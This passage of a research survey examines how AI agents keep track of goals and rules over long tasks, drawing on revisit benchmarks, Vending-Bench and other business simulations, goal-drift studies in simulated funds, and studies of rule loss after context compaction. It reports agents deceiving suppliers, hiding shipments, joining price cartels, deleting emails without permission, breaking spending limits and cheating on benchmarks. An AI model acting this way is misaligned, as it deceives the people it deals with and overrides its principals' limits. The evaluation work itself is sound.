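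The third return also comes later than the first, so the decline could be due to elapsed time rather than the number of returns. LoopBench provides a rough check. Over 32 chunks, Matrix-Game 2 scored 0.422 when the camera left and returned once, and 0.462 when it did so twice. The extra return didn't lower the score, although each absence was shorter.

The direction of the second turn also matters. When the camera turned left and back twice, the similarity of the whole view fell by 0.126 between the two returns. When it looked up and back the second time, the similarity fell by 0.278. Some models can't carry out the upward turn. Matrix-Game 3's error in following the commanded rotation was 0.373 with two left turns and 1.008 when the second turn was upward. The extra drop from looking up was 0.152 across all returns and 0.090 among returns accurate to within 15 degrees, though the second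 figure comes from far fewer videos and only seven models.

### What should have changed in the meantime?

If a user turns on a bath tap, looks out of the window for ten seconds and turns back, the water should be higher. But the revisit scores above would be better if the level had not changed.

WorldMemBench has 60 cases of this kind. Each has a starting state, an action such as slicing a pepper or erasing a drawing, and an expected next state. The camera shows the action beginning, turns away and comes back. More than one picture could then be correct, since nobody can say exactly how many slices there should be. A model judge therefore answers eight yes-or-no questions about each video, covering whether the action has progressed when the camera returns, whether the change lasted, the final state, and cause and effect. If the action never visibly begins, the video scores zero on all eight.

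| Model | Actions begun, out of 60 | Overall score | Score when begun | Static similarity of environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot World | 56 | 0.808 | 0.866 | 0.728 |
| YUME | 54 | 0.775 | 0.861 | 0.682 |
| Evoke | 49 | 0.706 | 0.865 | 0.762 |
| LingBot World v2 | 53 | 0.696 | 0.788 | 0.694 |
| DreamX World | 39 | 0.563 | 0.865 | 0.610 |
| SANA-WM | 35 | 0.415 | 0.711 | 0.537 |
| HY-WorldPlay | 19 | 0.294 | 0.928 | 0.947 |
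| Matrix-Game 3.5 | 23 | 0.240 | 0.625 | 0.620 |
| Matrix-Game 3 | 3 | 0.046 | 0.917 | 0.782 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that a model can preserve a scene well and still be unreliable when the scene should change, and HY-WorldPlay is their main example. The overall score is the share of actions a model begins multiplied by its score on those actions, and most of the differences between models come from the share begun. HY-WorldPlay began only 19 actions but scored highest on those. Its weakness is in beginning actions such as slicing a pepper, and that has little to do with memory.

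Its 19 actions may have been the easy ones, so the scores in the fourth column aren't a fair ranking either. Six of the nine models score between 0.86 and 0.93 in that column, which suggests that models have less trouble keeping an event going than starting one. But a model might pause the event while the camera is away, resume it when the camera returns, and still get some of the questions right.

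The judge's overall scores correlated at 0.732 with human reviewers' scores on 50 videos. The reviewers also gave zero to any action that hadn't begun, so part of this agreement is about whether the action started. Correlations for the four separate topics ranged from 0.401 for cause and effect to 0.684 for progress on return.

A memory that retrieves old frames could make this task harder, because an old frame shows the pepper whole. Zhou and colleagues tested this with LingBot World v2 by giving it its entire history, only the most recent frames, or recent frames plus older ones that show the same direction. The version with selected older frames did best, scoring 0.675 for the final state, compared with 0.592 for the entire history and 0.600 for recent frames alone. The old frames evidently didn't often restore the scene to its earlier state. The lead over the entire history was 10 of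 120 questions, from one run of each version.

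## Can an agent run a business for a simulated year without losing track?

A simulated business is a common test of whether an agent stays coherent over thousands of steps. Current models can easily order stock, set a price or answer an email. If an agent does these jobs well in the first month and badly in the tenth, it has probably lost track of something, because each job is no harder than before. The simulation also records cash, stock and orders exactly, so a program can score the outcome without a model judge.

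*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) introduced the test that most later ones cite. In a conference talk with the same title, Petersson (2026) said that their company, Andon Labs, started with a vending machine because a whole business had seemed too ambitious.

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate the machine. It can search the web, exchange emails with suppliers, and check its money and stockroom. A second agent stands in for a human helper and fills the machine, collects the cash and sets prices on request. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, writes the suppliers' replies and gives each product a usual price, normal sales and a sensitivity to price. A program uses these values to calculate daily sales, adjusting for the weather, the season and the day of the week.

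The agent sees only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but it can save notes in three kinds of storage. A run lasts 2,000 messages, or ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs used about 25 million tokens and took five to ten hours. The score is net worth, which is cash plus unsold goods at the price the agent paid for them. Each model had five runs, and these are some of the results:

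| Operator | Average net worth | Lowest net worth | Average units sold | Days until sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 86 |
| One person | $844 | $844 | 344 | 67 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 89 | 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 | 65 |

The person played once, for five hours, and was still selling when the session ended on day 67. The o3-mini runs seem to have lasted over 100 days on average, so the person earned more per day (about $5, compared with $4) despite finishing with less money.

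Results varied widely between runs of the same model. Sonnet sold 1,560 items on average but none in its worst run. Gemini 1.5 Flash had one good run, and its other four failed within days without a sale.

### From a late delivery to the FBI

Most of the failures began when the agent tried to stock goods that had not yet arrived. A supplier confirmed an order and gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent told its helper to fill the machine. The goods sometimes arrived later in the day, so the helper reported an error. Checking again that evening would have solved the problem.

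In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the error as a system failure. It also misstated a rule, writing that the business would fail after ten days without sales, when the limit was ten days without paying the $2 fee. It emailed executives who didn't exist and announced that the business was closed. When the fee kept appearing, it reported a financial crime to the FBI. It then answered every instruction to continue by declaring the business dead, until it sent an empty reply almost 700 messages later.

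Other models failed less dramatically. In one run, o3-mini began writing its tool calls as plain text and did nothing else for about 1,300 messages. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its starting money. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock only once, before the goods arrived, then threatened the supplier with legal action for not delivering. The deadlines it gave the supplier shrank from 30 days to one second.

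Agents rarely recovered from these loops. Gemini 2.0 Flash was an exception. It had abandoned the task by message 245, but more than 800 messages later it inferred from the date on an old email that the goods had arrived, and it started selling again.

It's debatable how much of this is lost coherence. Sonnet's first mistake was misreading a recent email, which could happen in a short task. After that, it was entirely consistent with its own statement that the business had closed. Its actions contradicted the instructions and the state of the simulation, so an evaluator who compared its messages only with one another would have missed the failure.

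### Was the context window to blame?

Backlund and Petersson checked whether agents stopped selling when their 30,000-token memory filled up. On average, Sonnet stopped 51 days after its memory filled up, and Haiku stopped 24 days before. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the memory filled up and the day sales stopped was only 0.167. Backlund and Petersson conclude that memory limits don't cause the breakdowns.

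The correlation is weak evidence for this because it depends on a single model. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25, but its memory didn't fill until day 111. Without Gemini 2.0 Pro, the correlation is 0.81. Even a high correlation wouldn't prove that full memory causes failure, because a model that writes little per simulated day could both fill its memory later and stop selling later.

The timing of the failures is also ambiguous evidence. Seven of the nine models stopped selling after their memory was full. The input stops growing at that point, which counts against the idea that agents fail because their input keeps growing. But the oldest messages also start to disappear then, which fits the idea that agents fail because they lose earlier information.

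Backlund and Petersson tested the effect of memory directly by giving GPT-4o mini 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens of it, and the model did worse with more memory. They tested only one weak model, with five runs per setting, but together with the misread emails, the result suggests that extra memory alone wouldn't have prevented most of these failures.

### A full year and a single number

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* runs for a simulated year and scores only the final bank balance. According to the research group Epoch AI, it adds adversarial suppliers, late or failed deliveries, and customers who demand refunds. The leaderboard gives averages over five runs. The table adds three results from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which used six runs per model.

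| Model | Final balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 ± $1,074 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 ± $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 ± $1,181 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 ± $1,338 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |

These scores are from September 2026 and include neither Claude Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra.

Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 differ by $245, far less than either margin, so these results are not enough to rank them. GPT-6 Astra's lead over Opus 5 is about four standard errors if the margins are standard deviations between runs, but less than two if they are already standard errors.

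Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn $63,000 in a year. GPT-6 Astra earned about a quarter of that. Epoch AI compares the scores with this estimate when it writes that the top models reach only a small fraction of skilled human performance. If the estimate is too high, the models are closer to a good human player than this comparison suggests. The only measured human result for either version is from the one beginner in the original test.

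### Two companies and an online shop

Three later benchmarks use businesses that are harder to run. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) puts the agent in charge of a startup that does contract work for six clients. About a third of the clients are dishonest. Once the agent accepts a task from one of them, the work at least triples, so the deadline becomes nearly impossible to meet. The agent sees only its last 20 turns, so it has to keep notes on what it learns.

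*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) simulates a subscription software company. The agent sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large customers, but it can't see how satisfied its customers are, and many decisions take weeks to have an effect.

*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) uses an online shop with 98,843 products and their daily sales from the Chinese wholesale site 1688. The agent acts twice a day. It pays for each order immediately, but refunds and bad reviews arrive later.

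| | YC-Bench | CEO-Bench | MerchantBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated time | One year | 500 days | 365 days |
| Starting money | $200,000 | $1 million | 2,000 yuan and a 1,000-yuan deposit |
| Memory | Last 20 turns and notes | A notes file, with everything else cleared each week | Compressed history |
| Runs | 36 (12 models, three each) | 48 (16 models, three each) | 48 (eight models, two frameworks, three each) |
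| Best model result | $1.27 million on average | $12.6 million in its best run | 59,460 yuan on average |
| Comparison | A program that takes the best-paid task | A program with fixed rules: $15.8 million | Three people: 217,610 yuan on average; a program: 24,480 |

Most models did badly. In YC-Bench, three models averaged over $1 million and seven finished with less than they started with. In CEO-Bench, only three of 16 models finished any run above the starting balance. In MerchantBench, the best combination of model and framework earned 27.3% of the average for three people who had no experience of running an online shop.

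Simple programs did surprisingly well. The one in CEO-Bench beat every model by keeping its prices fixed and concentrating on a few customer groups. Chen and colleagues chose its settings by trying out many alternatives in the simulator, and the models had no such chance to learn which plan worked. The program may therefore have won partly because its plan was better, and not only because it couldn't forget the plan. The program in MerchantBench, which checks the shop daily and fills empty slots from the market report, beat six of the 16 combinations.

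### Three runs are not many

CEO-Bench ranks models by their best run. GPT-5.6 Sol comes second with $11.3 million, but it went bankrupt around day 190 in both of its other runs, so its average was about $3.8 million. Qwen 3.7 Max, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 survived all 500 days in every run, but none of them finished with more than $366,000. A ranking by reliability would look very different from the published one. All three runs also used the same random seed, so they are little evidence of how a model would do in a different market.

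The top of the MerchantBench ranking is uncertain too. Qwen3.7-Max averaged 59,460 yuan with Hermes, a framework that adds planning and memory tools, and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 52,930. But Qwen's standard deviation over three runs was 55% of its average, so its standard error is about 19,000 yuan, nearly three times the gap between the two models.

The framework can matter as much as the model. With a simpler framework, Qwen3.7-Max averaged only 20,660 yuan. In CEO-Bench, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in their makers' coding tools than in the researchers' minimal framework, where they took more turns per simulated day.

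Three to five runs are especially likely to miss rare collapses. If a model has a 20% chance of going bankrupt in each run, the chance of seeing no bankruptcy is 51% in three runs and 33% in five.

### Why money is a poor measure of consistency

In the original Vending-Bench, an agent that broke down early could outscore one that kept working. Simulated time moves forward only when the agent uses a tool, so an agent that refuses to act pays no more fees. Sonnet's lowest score, $476, is its starting balance minus twelve daily fees. GPT-4o sold at least 108 items in every run but averaged $335, less than Gemini 1.5 Flash, which failed early four times.

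The scoring rule also hid forgetfulness in the run with the highest net worth. Sonnet kept ordering new goods when the machine ran low instead of using what it had in storage. This did not lower the score because unsold goods counted at their purchase price. Vending-Bench 2 fixes the problem by counting only money.

A low balance can result from poor business skills alone. GPT-4o mini sold more items than the human player but charged too little for them. Claude Opus 4.8 earned less than the older Opus 4.7, and Petersson connects this with Anthropic's removal of a part of the training meant to teach business skills. If that is the reason, the model may have been just as coherent despite its lower score. Better conduct could also have reduced its earnings, as Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that it took part in fewer price cartels than earlier models.

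An agent can also lose money by being gullible. When Andon Labs had Gemini 3.1 Pro run a real café in Stockholm, a customer claimed to have a 99% discount, and the agent explained how to get the staff to apply it. The error came from trusting the customer, not from forgetting an earlier decision.

In CEO-Bench, a more systematic test, Chen and colleagues cut the simulation from 500 days to 50, and every model they tested still finished below its starting balance. Much of the difficulty therefore has little to do with length. However, the 50-day version may be hard for a different reason, because a new company pays for development and advertising before most of its revenue arrives.

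An agent can finish with a good balance despite breaking its promises. GPT-6 Sol has the second-highest score in Vending-Bench 2, and it kept goods it hadn't paid for. Andon Labs also found that Opus 5.5 denied terms it had agreed with suppliers, and that Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. If an agent accepts a supplier's price in one email and denies accepting it in a later one, the two emails form a contradiction pair, but the contradiction makes the agent money.

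These agents had not necessarily lost track of anything. Opus 4.6 promised a customer a $3.50 refund, noted in its reasoning that it had never sent the money, and went back and forth over whether to pay. Claude Fable 5 considered skipping a payment on the grounds that the customers were part of a simulation. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that models find ways to justify such conduct to themselves. The final balance doesn't show whether agents remember their rules or whether they follow them, which are separate questions.

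Some of the money may also come from weaknesses in the simulator. Chen and colleagues point out that a supplier played by a language model can reward an agent for promises no real supplier would accept. CEO-Bench therefore uses explicit rules for almost everything.

### Repeated mistakes and ignored notes

Pan, Lian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Business Arena* that profit alone can't explain why an agent succeeds or fails. They tested 15 models in a simulated export business, where 51% of runs lost money, and traced gains and losses to the purchases, prices and other decisions that caused them. This approach can help show whether an agent lost coherence or used bad judgment.

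Repeated mistakes are one sign that an agent has lost track. In YC-Bench, an agent can't recognize dishonest clients at first, so accepting one of their tasks is reasonable. Accepting more after several failures means the agent didn't learn, didn't remember or didn't act on what it knew. Dishonest clients offered 32% of the available tasks, and half the models accepted them at a higher rate than that. The three best models accepted them at about a quarter of the next best model's rate.

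An agent can repeat a mistake all year and still make money. Gemini 3 Flash ran the same four commands every turn, accepted 12 tasks from dishonest clients and failed all 12. It still finished with an average of $394,000, the fifth-best result, because its other work covered the losses. He et al. attribute 47% of bankruptcies to dishonest clients, but their results list 14 bankruptcies, and no whole number out of 14 rounds to 47%.

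An agent's notes can show where it lost track. He et al. describe coherence as a chain in which an agent notices something, records it, retrieves it and acts on it. In the first Vending-Bench, Sonnet wrote long daily summaries but never read them, so it failed at retrieval. YC-Bench shows the model its notes every turn, so an agent that ignores them has failed at the last step, acting on them.

The main example in YC-Bench is Claude Sonnet 4.6. At turn 7 it wrote down a correct formula for checking whether a deadline was feasible, and a rule to do one task at a time. At turn 8 it accepted four tasks without checking any of their deadlines. YC-Bench calls this a gap between reasoning and execution, but the instructions given to every model say to run several tasks at once when possible. Sonnet may have broken its own rule to follow those instructions, though they are a weaker excuse for skipping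 the deadline checks.

Two other cases are clearer. Claude Opus 4.6, the highest earner, put a client on its blacklist, then accepted a task from that client months later. Grok 4.20 correctly noted that it was running out of money, but with six days of funds left, it took a task from a client with whom it had never succeeded.

He et al. report that note-taking was the strongest predictor of success. The three best models wrote often, with 2.7 to 10.6 notes per 100 turns. But Sonnet 4.6 went bankrupt in two of three runs despite writing 4.6 notes per 100 turns, while Kimi K2.5 wrote only 0.6 and came fourth. Strong models also checked tasks more carefully, so their note-taking may reflect general ability. Notes weren't the only form of memory either, because an agent could look up its successes and failures with each client at any time.

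Giving agents more of their recent history helped only up to a point. He and colleagues tested four models with windows of 20 to 50 turns. Three did best at 30 turns, and GPT-5.4 did best at 20. All four did worse with longer windows, much as GPT-4o mini did with a larger memory in the vending machine test.

### Has the agent stopped, or is there nothing to do?

The simplest measure of whether an agent keeps going is the number of days until sales stop. MerchantBench has a more detailed one, the Sustained Window Rate. For every 30-day period, a program calculates the share of turns in which the agent used at least one of the shop's tools. The score is the lowest of these shares, so one idle month results in a low score even if the agent was busy for the other eleven.

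The three people and the simple program scored 100%, and the models' averages ranged from 10.6% to 99.4%. In one run, Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 that its shop could not recover, although it still had useful options. It then did nothing in 355 of its 523 remaining turns.

However, activity is only loosely related to money, with a correlation of 0.31 between the activity rate and final assets across the 16 combinations of model and framework. Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes earned the most with a rate of 22.2%, while the simple program had a perfect rate and earned less than half as much. A pointless check counts as activity, and a shop that is doing well may not need attention twice a day.

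The transcripts show failures that neither number captures. In one run, Qwen3.7-Max wrote on day 282 that the simulation would end on day 285, and it stopped filling empty slots in the shop even though 83 days remained. It noticed the mistake only after day 285 had passed. This is the clearest case in these benchmarks of an agent losing track of an established fact, and it comes from the combination that earned the most.

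In another run, Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly inferred that removing weak products would send more customers to the remaining ones, and saved this idea in its memory. It kept acting on the idea, cutting its range from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. Better memory would not have helped, because the agent remembered its theory. Shi and colleagues therefore distinguish between agents that stop operating the business and agents that stay active but fail to revise a bad policy.

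Letting sales stop can also be a sensible plan. In CEO-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol had no customers left by day 420 of its best run, and Opus 4.8 lost all of its customers around the middle. Counting the days until sales stop would class both as collapses, but they finished with the second- and third-highest balances of any model. Opus 4.8's notes suggest that its decline was partly deliberate, since they describe a change from growing the company to collecting what it could still earn. Chen and colleagues could tell this only by reading the notes, because a planned wind-down and an abandoned company look the same in the sales figures.

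## Do agents keep to the goals and rules they were given?

An agent that loses money in a simulated business may have stopped pursuing its goal, or it may just be bad at business. To tell these apart, a test needs a situation where the right action is easy to identify given the goal. If the agent then does something else, lack of skill is an unlikely explanation.

Some researchers use the term "goal drift" more broadly. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) apply it whenever a temporary subgoal takes over from the overall task. In one example, an agent's first search identifies the actress it needs to answer a question, but it then makes three more searches about the same film. This is inefficient, but the agent may still be trying to answer the question.

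### A fund manager under pressure

*Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) puts an agent in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) assigns it a goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. Each step is a quarter of a year, in which the agent receives a budget and a list of stocks. In one example, the polluting companies grow by 8–11% a quarter and the clean ones by less than 2%, so the agent can't maximize profits and minimize emissions at once.

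The agent then receives news articles and emails that favor the other goal. For example, a pension fund complains that the environmental mandate is costing retirees money. None of the messages contains a direct instruction to change goals.

There are two scores, each based on a comparison with a baseline run without pressure. Let *a* be the share of the available budget that the agent invests in stocks that fit its goal, and *h* the share of its final portfolio in stocks that don't. Then

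drift through action = *a*(baseline) − *a*(test)

drift through inaction = *h*(test) − *h*(baseline).

If the agent puts 80% of its budget into suitable stocks in the baseline run and 60% under pressure, its drift through action is 0.2. Drift through inaction applies only when the agent starts with unsuitable stocks it should sell. Negative results count as zero, and the final score is an average over 20 runs. Random variation can produce a positive score, because two runs that differ from their baselines by 0.1 in opposite directions average 0.05.

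Arike and colleagues tested four models that are now old. With a system prompt that only stated the goal, drift through action was 0.51–0.93 when the goal was profit and 0.25–0.37 when it was low emissions. A stronger prompt, which called this the agent's "one and only goal", reduced drift significantly for every model. All the baseline runs used the stronger prompt, so the scores for the simple prompt mix the effects of pressure and vaguer instructions. An agent with vague instructions might buy some clean stocks even without pressure.

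In a harder version, the agent first had to maximize profits until the fund reached $5 billion, then switch to minimizing emissions and sell its polluting stocks. The first phase lasted up to 64 steps, or about 91,000 tokens on average. All the models except Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted substantially, and they drifted more after a longer first phase. Sonnet had no drift through action in any of 240 runs and very little through inaction. The other models generally drifted more through inaction, so they were better at buying the right stocks than at selling the wrong ones.

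An agent that keeps the wrong stocks may still be able to state its goal, so Arike and colleagues asked each agent at the end what goal it was following. When the goal switch was combined with pressure, Sonnet always named the right goal, while GPT-4o mini usually named the wrong goal or a mixture of both goals. GPT-4o mini seems to have lost track of the goal, though its answers may only have described its recent behavior.

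Most of the drift scores were much lower when meaningless filler of the same length replaced the first phase, so length alone doesn't explain the drift. When nonsense replaced only the agent's own earlier replies, drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests that models copy the pattern of their past behavior, but most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

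### Taking over from an agent that has drifted

If agents copy past behavior, an agent that starts with a clean record has an advantage. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inherited Goal Drift*, using the same simulated fund and newer models. Their score describes the portfolio at a single step:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (suitable investments − unsuitable investments) / total budget.

The score equals the share in unsuitable stocks plus half the share left in cash. An agent with 60% in suitable stocks, 30% in unsuitable ones and 10% in cash scores 0.35. Unlike the original measure of drift through action, the score can return to zero after a temporary lapse.

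The agents had to maximize profits for 30 steps while messages pushed them to reduce emissions. GPT-4o-mini drifted, but the seven newer models and variants showed almost no drift in ten runs each. Each model then continued for ten steps from a 30-step run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, with the profit goal still in the system prompt.

A third experiment changed the goal itself. After 15 steps of pursuing profit, the system prompt switched to low emissions without any announcement.

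| Model | After taking over from GPT-4o-mini | After the goal changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Recovered consistently | Adopted the new goal |
| GPT-5-mini | Recovered consistently | Adopted the new goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | Usually knew the goal but struggled to pursue it | Usually adopted the new goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Did not recover consistently | Kept the old goal |
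| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | Usually knew the goal but struggled to pursue it | Adopted the new goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Continued to drift | Adopted the new goal |
| Qwen3-235B | Continued to drift | Kept the old goal |

When the record from GPT-4o-mini included a 32-step first phase with a different goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently got back to zero drift within ten steps.

These scores combine two different failures. In one takeover, Qwen3 adopted the wrong goal, praising a clean-energy stock as part of "our commitment to sustainability". In another experiment, where it continued from its own record, it failed to act on the right goal. It correctly stated that profit was its only objective and picked out two weak stocks to sell, but then kept them because it had "no explicit sell orders".

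A model that takes over also inherits the previous agent's portfolio, so its score stays high until it sells the old stocks. GPT-5-mini sold them consistently only when told in the system prompt that it could sell existing investments. Some of the inherited drift may therefore come from unclear instructions.

It's also debatable whether keeping the old goal after an unannounced change is drift. Those agents ignored their current instructions but stayed consistent with the goal they had followed for 15 steps.

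Agents drifted less in a simulated emergency room, where they had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. The drift score was the share of possible ordering mistakes found in the queue. After taking over from GPT-4o-mini under pressure, only Qwen3 still drifted noticeably. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a fund. The messages urged the agent to treat the sickest patients first, so a low drift score isn't necessarily good behavior.

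A test that starts with a clean history measures whether an agent begins to drift, but not whether it would correct drift already in its history. An agent could inherit such a history when a user switches models partway through a task, or when another agent hands over its work. The takeovers under pressure all continued from a single run by GPT-4o-mini, so they show that inherited drift can happen but not how common it is.

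An agent that resists one kind of pressure may still give in to another. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested coding agents whose system prompts conflicted with values such as privacy or security. The agents tended to break their instructions more over time when the pressure appealed to a safety-related value. GPT-5 mini, which resisted pressure in the simulated fund, drifted the most toward these values.

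### How a summary deletes a rule

In the fund simulation, the goal stays in the system prompt throughout. If a user instead states a rule during the conversation, compaction can remove it.

Suppose a user asks an agent to furnish an office and adds, "Don't place any order over $500 without asking me." The agent buys lamps for $420 and shelves for $310. When its context window fills up, a model writes this summary:

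> The task is to furnish the new office. The lamps ($420) and shelves ($310) are ordered, and both arrive on Friday. The next step is to order the chairs. The best quote so far is $800.

The summary is accurate and contains what the agent needs to continue. The agent then orders the chairs for $800. Nothing in its context forbids this, so an evaluator who compared the order only with the summary would find no mistake.

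Both earlier orders were below the limit, so the limit had never affected the agent's actions and might have looked unimportant to the summarizer. The agent is also unlikely to go back and check because, as *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) points out, an agent has little reason to look for missing information if it has no sign that anything is missing.

Chen (2026) measured this effect in *Governance Decay*. In each test session, the agent receives a rule and then routine work, has its history compacted, and then receives a request for something the rule forbids. Five of the nine rules are company policies, such as a $100 spending limit or a ban on emailing outsiders. The other four are safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. A program checks the agent's action, so the violation rate doesn't depend on a model judge.

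Seven models did each task three times in each condition:

| Condition | Sessions with a violation |
|---|---|
| No rule | 47% |
| Rule visible in the full history | 0% |
| History compacted | 30% |
| History compacted, rule added back word for word | 0% |

After compaction, the violation rate ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. The rate for the spending limit was 43% (9 of 21 sessions). Compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points for company policies but only 6 for safety norms, which models often follow without being told.

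Chen also had three model judges check whether 81 compacted histories still contained the rule. A majority of the judges found it in 18 histories and marked it as missing from the other 63. The violation rate was 0% when the rule survived and 40% when it was missing. One judge marked every rule as missing, so the rule may have survived in more than 18 histories.

To see whether the summary or the agent was to blame, Chen had three models write summaries for one another. The table gives the share of sessions with a violation for the five company policies:

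| Summary written by | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

Chen concludes that the violations depend only on the summarizer, but the agent also matters, though clearly less. With DeepSeek's summaries, the violation rate was 93% when DeepSeek was the agent and 33% when Claude was. Each figure comes from only 15 sessions.

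Chen deliberately made the summaries very short, so the overall rate of 30% isn't an estimate for agents in everyday use. In a separate test, 88% of 300-word summaries retained the rule, and 7% of sessions had violations. With 15-word summaries, 23% retained the rule, and 28% of sessions had violations.

Evidence from real coding sessions suggests that the problem also occurs with less extreme compression. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that summaries kept about 81% of users' constraints. They dropped prohibitions and instructions on working methods roughly six times as often as specifications of what to build. A spending limit is a prohibition, so it is in the group that summaries drop more often.

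Summarizers can drop constraints even when told to keep them. On a coding benchmark with three rules against cheating, the summary instructions explicitly called for constraints that should persist. GPT-5.3-Codex still dropped an average of 2.73 of the three rules at each compaction, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. But the cheating in these runs began before the first compaction, so the dropped rules can't explain why it started.

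Agents can also break a rule that is still in their context. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a user asks an agent to suggest emails to delete but adds, "don't act until I tell you to." Only 25 of 100 compaction summaries kept this rule. The agent later deleted emails without permission in 28 of the 75 sessions where the rule was missing (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where it survived (8%). When the user repeated the rule right after compaction, the agent still broke it in 13% of sessions. Some of these violations may be misunderstandings, because the user also sent messages such as "continue", which the agent could have taken as permission.

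The simplest protection is to store rules separately and add them back after each compaction. In Chen's main test, this took about 47 tokens and prevented every violation. Rules in the system prompt were also safe because the software did not compact that part of the history. However, somebody has to recognize a rule before the software can protect it, which is harder when a user only implies the rule.

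### A missing goal or the wrong object

Arjmandi (2026) argues in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* that goal drift covers at least two failures. In commitment drift, the goal is missing from later contexts, as when a summary leaves out the spending limit. In binding drift, the goal is still there but the agent connects it to the wrong object. For example, it might apply one supplier's $500 limit to another supplier.

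The two problems need different remedies. Adding the limit back fixes the first but not the second, where the agent needs a clear link between the limit and the right supplier.

The experimental evidence for the split is weak. Arjmandi built an agent for puzzle games with one component that stores its plan and another that binds goals to objects. Removing the plan store raised the rate of abandoned plans from 0 to 1, meaning the agent abandoned its plan at every step, while binding errors stayed at 0. But the experiment used only one game with three runs per setting, and the score was undefined in one of the three runs without the store.

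The result also follows largely from how the test works. Without the store, the agent never sees the plan, but the software still works out which plan the complete system would have followed and counts the agent as abandoning it when its actions don't match.

The experiment did not demonstrate binding drift. Removing the component that links goals to objects caused no binding errors, because other code already prevented them. The agent also failed to complete a level in any of its 52 runs, so the experiment does not show whether either remedy helps an agent succeed.

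Some failures fit neither category. Qwen3, for example, had the goal in its context and identified the right stocks to sell, but then kept them.

### Earlier requirements in a growing program

Software tasks can test many rules at once, because a program can check whether each earlier feature still works. *EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with 26 tasks, each with 5 to 15 rounds of requests. Some requests correct or replace earlier ones, so the tests after each round cover only the requirements that still apply.

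An agent normally continues from its own code, and its attempt ends as soon as it fails a round. In a second test, it starts each round from correct reference code. These are some of the results:

| Agent | Rounds passed with its own code, best of four attempts | Rounds passed from reference code, one attempt | Tasks completed with its own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.0% | 76.7% | 42.3% |
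| GPT-5.5 | 52.4% | 74.4% | 38.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.0% | 78.9% | 34.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 36.2% | 63.9% | 15.4% |

Shen and colleagues attribute much of the gap between the first two columns to problems that accumulate in the agent's own code. But the scoring rule would create a gap even without such problems. An agent that fails round 3 with its own code gets no credit for later rounds, while an agent given the reference code starts each round fresh. If an agent had a 77% chance of passing each round regardless of its earlier code, it would pass an average of 34% of nine rounds in a single attempt. Allowing four attempts raises the score, but how much depends on how often the attempts fail in the same places.

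Shen and colleagues classify 87–90% of the failures as missed requirements, so most had little to do with forgetting. Agents less often broke a feature that used to work, though this accounted for 18% of the strongest agents' failures in later rounds.

A newer benchmark measures preservation more directly. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, tested 12 models on 61 tasks in existing software projects. One task extends a drawing program. The user first asks for a menu that creates connected shapes, then for connectors that adjust when someone drags a shape. A stage counts as complete only if

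original features work = 1 and all requested features so far work = 1,

where each value is 0 if even one test fails. Adjustable connectors therefore earn no credit at that stage if the menu has stopped working.

Of the requirements that worked at first and were tested again, 11.4% failed a later check. The agents implemented 77.3% of requests containing new information on the first try. They were much less successful at repairs, fully correcting only 15.4% of failed stages within two further attempts after the user reported the problems.

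The models completed more tasks when they received the requirements in stages (51.6%) than when they received them all at the start (40.3%). They completed 64.1% when the user also reported failures, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 72.1% in that setting. Working in stages gives an agent more chances to return to its code, which may outweigh any difficulty in keeping track of earlier requests.

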